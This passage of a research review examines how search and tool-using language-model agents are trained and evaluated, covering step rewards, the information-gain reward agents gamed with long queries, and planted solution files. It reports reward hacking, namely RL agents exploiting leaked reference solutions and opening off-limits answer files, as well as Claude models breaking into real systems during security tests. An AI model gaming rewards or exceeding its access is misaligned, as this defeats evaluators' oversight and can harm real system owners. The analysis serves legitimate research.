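| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 40.5 | 29.7 |

The outcome reward did best in three of the five settings, but the ranking can change with batch size. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags, doubling the training batch from 32 to 64 questions raised the outcome-only score from 39.6% to 44.9% and moved it from third place to first. The results show that none of these step rewards is reliably better than the outcome reward, but they don't show that the outcome reward is best.

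To see how training changed the agents' searches, the researchers had the untrained model write a query from the same history at each step taken by the trained Qwen3-8B agents. The outcome-trained agent's queries found 37% of the supporting documents, compared with 42% for the untrained model's, but repeated fewer earlier results. GiGPO raised the share of supporting documents found from 40% to 50%, while its agent searched less often. The IGPO agent averaged three searches per question, and 40% of its results were repeats.

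Jin and colleagues had also found little benefit from step rewards. They added a small reward when an attempt ended in a wrong answer but had retrieved a passage containing the right one. Accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by up to 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the other. The reward applied to the whole attempt, so it did not depend on which query had retrieved the passage.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, show that this matters. They built 14,000 questions with labelled evidence, such as one about the dynasty of a Burmese king's father, which requires identifying the king, then the father, then the dynasty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the outcome reward plus credit for each new piece of evidence. They measured F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

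| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.25 |
| Evidence credit added to the whole attempt | 52.64 |
| Credit given to queries, but shuffled between attempts | 52.22 |
| Credit given to the query that found the evidence | 54.34 |

Shuffling removed about two-thirds of the gain, so most of the benefit came from crediting the right query. The trained agent still found none of the labelled evidence for 551 of 1,200 test questions, down from 616 with outcome-only training. It was no better at answering with the same amount of evidence, so it had mainly learned to search. Unlike IGPO, this method needs labelled evidence for every training question, which may explain why it was more reliable.

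### A reward for each query and how to exploit it

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, reward each query without such labels. After search t, they compare the model's confidence in the correct answer y* with what it would have been if the search had returned irrelevant passages:

IGₜ = log π(y* | real results) − average of log π(y* | random results)

Here π is the model's probability for the answer, and the random results come from searches for other questions. The logarithms are natural and averaged over the answer's tokens, or word pieces. In one example, the model has to name the father of the founder of experimental psychology. A search for the founder returned a passage naming Wilhelm Wundt and his father, Maximilian. The log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" was −1.82 with this passage and −3.54 with random ones, a gain of 1.72, which makes the answer's tokens about 5.6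 times as probable on average (geometric mean).

Like the 2016 intrinsic reward, this measures confidence in the truth, so the trainer must know the answer. Training adds

0.3 × IGₜ / (number of tokens in the query)

to the advantage of every token in the query. Without the division, a query of 20 tokens would collect twice as much credit as one of 10 tokens that returned the same passages. When the researchers removed it, the agent exploited the reward by writing abnormally long queries, and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.8%.

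An agent can also avoid bad scores by not searching. Liang and colleagues therefore multiply negative gains by 0.1. With full penalties, the agent searched less and less, and its accuracy dropped to 39.1%, below the 40.3% it reached with no information-gain reward.

Some of those penalties would have been undeserved. A model that already knew the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 searched for the date and found a correct passage that also mentioned 1887. The passage left it less confident in 1889 than random passages did, for a gain of −0.24. The researchers set all gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero to filter out such cases. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) attributes negative gains to misleading passages and imperfect belief updates. But even a perfect reasoner can have negative gains, as when it hears a growl from the wrong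 side in the Tiger problem.

The agent could also exploit the summary it writes after each search. The formula counts the summary as part of the real results, so the agent could earn credit for a query by writing a good guess there. This probably had little effect, because accuracy was almost the same (42.8%) when the comparison kept the agent's summary and replaced only the passages.

The finished agent averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one document and 2.4 on those that need several. A similar agent without the query reward averaged 2.0 and 2.3, so the reward mainly reduced unnecessary searches on single-document questions.

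### Stopping too early

*CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites that steer them towards particular products. Its reviewers read 200 randomly chosen runs and found that agents that failed had often settled for an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. Successful agents searched more widely, but both successful and unsuccessful agents often stated that they had searched enough. Taking one of the first acceptable options is reasonable when a site lists products in an unbiased order, but a seller who controls the order can exploit this habit by putting an inferior product first.

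Agents also miss material when their later queries are too narrow. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents look for the papers that inspired a new piece of research, and about half of those papers did not appear in any of the searches in an agent's run. A single list of the retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of them. In some runs, the follow-up searches narrowed to one subtopic and missed papers outside it, so searching longer in the same way might not have helped.

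The limit on searches during training also affects when an agent stops. Zhao and colleagues' outcome-trained Qwen3-8B agent could make up to four searches per question in training. When they raised the limit to 32 for the test, it still made about 1.7 searches per question, and its accuracy stayed at 49.5%. An agent trained with a limit of eight had not learned to work with fewer searches, and it scored 44.3% when the test also allowed eight but only 21.0% when the test allowed four.

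### Searching without need

An outcome reward does not penalize unnecessary searches. In *SAAS* (2026), an agent trained on outcome reward relied increasingly on searching, and the share of redundant steps rose to about 50%. Fixed penalties did not reliably solve the problem, because the right amount of searching changes as the agent improves. Outcome reward does not always lead to excessive searching. Zhao and colleagues' agent searched little and seldom repeated itself.

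Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, measured wasted searches by six agents on 830 difficult questions for which people had labelled the relevant documents in the collection. Between 77% and 94% of searches added no new evidence. After an agent had found a document containing the answer, 58% to 74% of its later searches added nothing. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no answer to 38% of the questions, mostly because search results had filled its memory.

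Stopping every agent after 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of its correct answers, assuming that stopping earlier did not change the answers. But a limit would not fix most of the failures. Unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and in roughly half or more of them the agent never found a document containing the answer. On the 366 questions where some agents found such a document and others didn't, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest.

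Liu, Zhu and colleagues recommend that when an agent's searches stop producing evidence, it should stop if it already has what it needs and otherwise try a different line of inquiry. Their agents had no access to the relevance labels, so an agent following this advice would have to judge for itself whether its evidence was sufficient.

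## Agents that find information and ignore it

The search agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied were looking for a document containing the answer, and once they found one, they usually answered correctly. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do with useful information they are not looking for. They put the complete answer to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. The agents often saw the answer and continued without using it.

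### Planting the answer

Engländer and colleagues call this method solution injection. They applied it to three benchmarks:

- In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes 80 tasks by typing commands, for example to process data or configure a server. The researchers added a file called solution.sh to its working folder.
- In SWE-Bench Verified, an agent repairs faults in real software. The researchers added the same kind of file.
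- In AppWorld, an agent does everyday jobs, such as managing email and calendars, through simulated apps. The researchers added a command that returns the full solution, and listed it in the help text.

An agent discovers the answer when the name of the file or command appears in its terminal output. It interacts with the answer when it issues any command that mentions it, for example to open the file. Each agent normally attempted every task ten times. If it used the answer in c of those attempts, the probability that k attempts picked from the ten include at least one use is

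1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that used the answer in two attempts out of ten scores 20% for one attempt, 78% for five and 100% for ten. The researchers average this over all tasks, and calculate discovery and task success in the same way.

The table gives percentages for single attempts. Command A is a model from Cohere that the researchers had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

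| Benchmark | Model | Found the answer | Used it | Used it when found | Success without a planted answer | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 | 28.0 | 45.1 |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
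| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 | Not reported | 42.2 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

On Terminal-Bench, the paper reports that agents found the solution in 79–81% of all attempts and used it in 37–50%. Once an agent had seen the solution file, it used it 46–63% of the time. The paper concludes that even well-configured agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, but on this benchmark that is true of only one of the three models, gpt-oss-120b. On AppWorld, the gap between finding and using solutions is very large for all three. However, the AppWorld prompt tells agents to read the help text before they start, so the high discovery rate there is weak evidence of how well they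 explore.

Another test shows how much gpt-oss-120b lost by ignoring the file. When the prompt told it to find and run solution.sh, it did so in 95% of attempts and completed 81.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, about 37 points above its 44.5% success rate without the file. Leaving the file for it to find, without that instruction, raised the rate by only 11 points. The value of information was high, because opening the file takes one command and the agent was more likely than not to fail without it.

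Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would define curiosity more strictly. In their account, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions partly to improve them, and retains what it learns. Opening a file labelled as the answer would not qualify, since an agent might do that only to finish its task.

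### Reasoning effort, prompts and tools

With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b used the planted answer more often on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, its use rose from 11% at low effort to 28% at medium and 37% at high. Finding the file more often explains only part of this increase, because use also rose from 18% to 46% among attempts that found it. On SWE-Bench, use rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, but on AppWorld it never exceeded 0.5%.

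Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the answer in 23% of Terminal-Bench attempts. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29%, and an instruction to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37%. The main Terminal-Bench results use this last prompt, so gpt-oss-120b was also failing to follow an instruction when it saw solution.sh and ignored it. Part of its apparent lack of curiosity may therefore be poor instruction-following.

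Engländer and colleagues gave agents either a command line alone or a command line and a dedicated file editor, inside two different scaffolds (the programs that run the agent's loop of reasoning and acting). The tools had the opposite effect from what one might expect. The Command A model in this table had trained on software repairs. All figures are percentages on SWE-Bench with the answer planted.

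| Model and scaffold | Used when found, command line only | Used when found, with editor | Success, command line only | Success, with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18 | 11 | 46.9 | 50.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18 | 9 | 12.0 | 48.6 |
| Command A, Terminus | 23 | 20 | 42.7 | 44.6 |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 12 | 6 | 25.2 | 35.2 |

Engländer and colleagues write that removing the editor roughly doubles use of the answer, but this holds only with SWE-agent. Agents that opened the file did so at about the same point with the editor (median step 18) as without it (median step 15), so the editor seems to have kept some agents from opening it at all rather than delaying them. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to the code it expects to change.

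These results conflict with the paper's claim that the configurations that maximise curiosity also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. The claim fits the prompt results, since the prompt to investigate every file also gave the highest single-attempt success on ordinary Terminal-Bench, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt. But it does not fit the tool results, since gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent opened planted answers more often with the command line alone than with the editor, yet solved only 5.8% of ordinary SWE-Bench tasks that way, compared with 50.8% with the editor.

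Following up a clue can also be a poor use of effort. In one Terminal-Bench variant, the researchers encrypted the answer and left a hint explaining how to decrypt it. The agent used it in only 20% of attempts and completed 37.9% of tasks, fewer than when nothing was planted.

### Narrow and broad training

Engländer and colleagues tested whether training affects this behaviour by fine-tuning one version of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broad range of terminal tasks. They regard AppWorld as a narrow part of that range because four of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks involve the same kind of work. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and Command A learned to imitate the shortest successful one. The researchers trained each version three times with different seeds. The table shows average results on AppWorld with the answer planted.

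| Measure | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Success within ten attempts | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Used the answer on one attempt | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Used the answer within ten attempts | 41.5% | 26.9% |

An agent can solve more tasks than another on one attempt but fewer over ten if its attempts are all alike. An agent that only ever solves the same 44% of tasks stays at 44% after ten attempts, while one with an independent 20% chance on each attempt at every task reaches about 89%. Engländer and colleagues therefore argue that narrow training reduces the variety of solutions an agent tries.

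The evidence for this is weak. The 65.8% comes from the paper's main results, but the three training runs average 66.7%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 57 tasks, so broad training's advantage over ten attempts is only one or two tasks. The scores of individual runs also overlap between the two versions.

The difference in how often the agents used the answer is more convincing, because every broadly trained run used it more often than every narrowly trained one. The paper is inconsistent here too. For narrow training over ten attempts, its text gives 29.8% and its tables give 26.9%. The tables are right, since the three runs scored 33.3%, 26.3% and 21.1%, which average 26.9%.

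On Terminal-Bench, narrow training seems to have affected how often the model found the answer rather than how often it used an answer it had found. The AppWorld-trained model found the answer in 65% of attempts and used it in 41%, compared with 80% and 50% for the broadly trained model. Both used the answer in 63% of the attempts that found it, and a third version, trained on software repairs, did so in 65%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that curiosity does not transfer between domains. The SWE-Bench results give it some support, because there the version trained on repairs used 23% of the answers it found and the broadly trained one used 16%. Transfer depended on the test, as it did for PAPRIKA's games.

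The comparison also does not show that fine-tuning suppressed the model's earlier curiosity, because the researchers do not report how often Command A used planted answers before this training. They could hardly have learned much from such a test, since a version trained only on general tool use solved 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and almost none in AppWorld.

All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Engländer and colleagues hypothesise that an agent trained to imitate successful attempts learns to look for what it expects, because the observations in those attempts nearly always fit the plan, and that RL then strengthens the habit. They ran no RL experiment to test this. They tried three kinds of supervised training meant to make agents notice more, including one in which files vanished and reappeared partway through a task, but none increased use of the planted answer.

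Evidence is mixed on whether RL teaches agents to use the information they find. The agents that Zou and colleagues trained came to rely less on the answers they received. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore simulated environments for up to 100 steps without a task, and counted how many of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Agents trained by RL on task reward alone kept returning to a few familiar things. Agents that also received a reward for discoveries explored more widely and then did better at the tasks. However, this experiment mainly concerns finding information, whereas the problem in AppWorld was using it. By contrast, *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in RL training exploited reference solutions left in their environments to obtain reward. RL can evidently teach an agent to use an answer it was not meant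 to have if doing so earns reward.

### Did the agents overlook the answer or decline it?

An agent might ignore a planted answer because using it looks like cheating, in which case a low score would indicate good behaviour.

Engländer and colleagues looked for deliberate avoidance in the agents' written reasoning. They had GLM-4.7 classify the three turns after each sighting in attempts where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the answer but did not use it. GLM-4.7 found no case on any benchmark in which an agent rejected the answer because it suspected a trap. Most often the reasoning did not mention the answer, as in at least 97% of the SWE-Bench cases and, for the two models, 78% and 99.6% of the AppWorld cases.

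On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the answer without planning to look at it in 45% of the cases, and stated a preference for solving the task independently in another 5%. For this model and benchmark, the paper's discussion goes too far in describing the agents as if they had never made the observation.

The classification also had no category for an agent that thought using the answer would be cheating. Such a case would probably have counted as a preference for its own approach, or as a mention without follow-up. The prompt may have encouraged this thought by telling the agent to complete the task "all by yourself". In context, this meant not asking the user for help, but an agent could read it more broadly. An agent may also have reasons that it does not write down. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that information relevant to a task can be available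 inside a model without governing what it does, and cautions that written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind a decision.

I would still bet that these models ignore the information by oversight rather than out of restraint, because restraint explains too little of the rest of the data. When the researchers renamed the Terminal-Bench file to README.md, which doesn't suggest cheating, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of attempts, almost the same rate as before.

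When the agent found solution.sh, a generic message asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised use of the file from 37% to 53%. An agent that had already decided not to cheat would have had little reason to respond to the message, unless it took it as permission.

Restraint may matter more in newer models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the solutions and grading tests in a separate folder, with a note describing its contents. They counted opening these files as reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Without instructions about the files, five 2026 models opened the solution in 17% to 39% of attempts. When the prompt told them not to access solution or test files, they opened either kind in 0% to 7%, so they could decline an answer when they knew it was off limits. The researchers did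 not record whether agents that left the folder alone had noticed it, so it is unclear how much of the restraint without instructions was deliberate.

The same action counts as curiosity in one study and misconduct in the other. A cleaner test of whether agents use what they find would involve information they are clearly allowed to use.

### Overlooking ordinary information

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In 10 of the AppWorld failures and 20 of the ALFWorld failures, the agent had already seen the information it needed but acted against it. In another 11 AppWorld failures and 8 ALFWorld failures, it had never obtained the information. For example, one agent was asked to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one app and never checked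 the others.

Their remedy is to pause the agent before any action that changes something, such as placing an order. A second agent rereads the record for relevant facts, looks up any that are missing, and blocks the action if it conflicts with them. On the harder AppWorld test set, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6% without further training. Because the second agent both recalls old facts and gathers new ones, it is unclear how much of the gain came from recovering overlooked information. The samples of failures are also small. But using these facts would not have been cheating, so a reluctance to cheat cannot explain why the agent ignored them.

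Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the Claude models which broke into real systems during security tests "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" that they were on the real internet.

### Testing assumptions before acting

*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) introduces InfoSeeker, a set of prompts that has an existing language model check its understanding of the environment in a separate step before planning the task. InfoSeeker involves no training. The model first plans small experiments to test its understanding, without trying to reach the goal. It then runs them, summarises the results, and plans the task. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

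Suppose a robot arm always lands one unit to the right of where the planner sends it, and the target is (1, 2). If the planner aims directly at the target, the arm lands at (2, 2). If the planner first sends the arm to (1, 1) and reads its position as (2, 1), it can infer the error and then reach the target by aiming at (0, 2). One test is enough because the error is constant.

Fang and Ke built a suite of text-based tasks with hidden faults like this one. For each task, the table compares InfoSeeker's success rate within 100 steps with that of the best of four other planning methods.

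| Hidden fault | Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker | Gemini Flash 2.0, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm lands off target | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Robot's directions are reversed | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Paint container is already dirty | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Unknown block in storage, one stack to build | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
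| Unknown block in storage, several stacks | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The abstract's "74% absolute performance gain" is the difference between 80% and 6% on the robot-arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was 10 points. Averaged over all six rows, InfoSeeker succeeded 53% of the time with Gemini, compared with 18% for the best single alternative. With GPT-4o, the averages were 40% and 24%. On TravelPlanner, an established benchmark, InfoSeeker scored 6.11% against 5.56%, which would be a difference of one task in 180.

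The other planners often had the evidence they needed. In one episode with reversed directions, a planner kept ordering the robot forward and then right, although the robot went backward and then left each time. Warning the planners that they might have misunderstood the environment helped little. On the task with one stack and an unknown block, the best of them reached 28% with the warning, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. Showing an ordinary planner examples of InfoSeeker's successful tests did not help it detect wrong paint labels.

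InfoSeeker instructs the model to run tests, so its results do not show that the model would notice an anomaly unprompted. Fang and Ke examined InfoSeeker's failures at stacking blocks and found that the most common cause was that the model drew a misleading or irrelevant conclusion from the test results.
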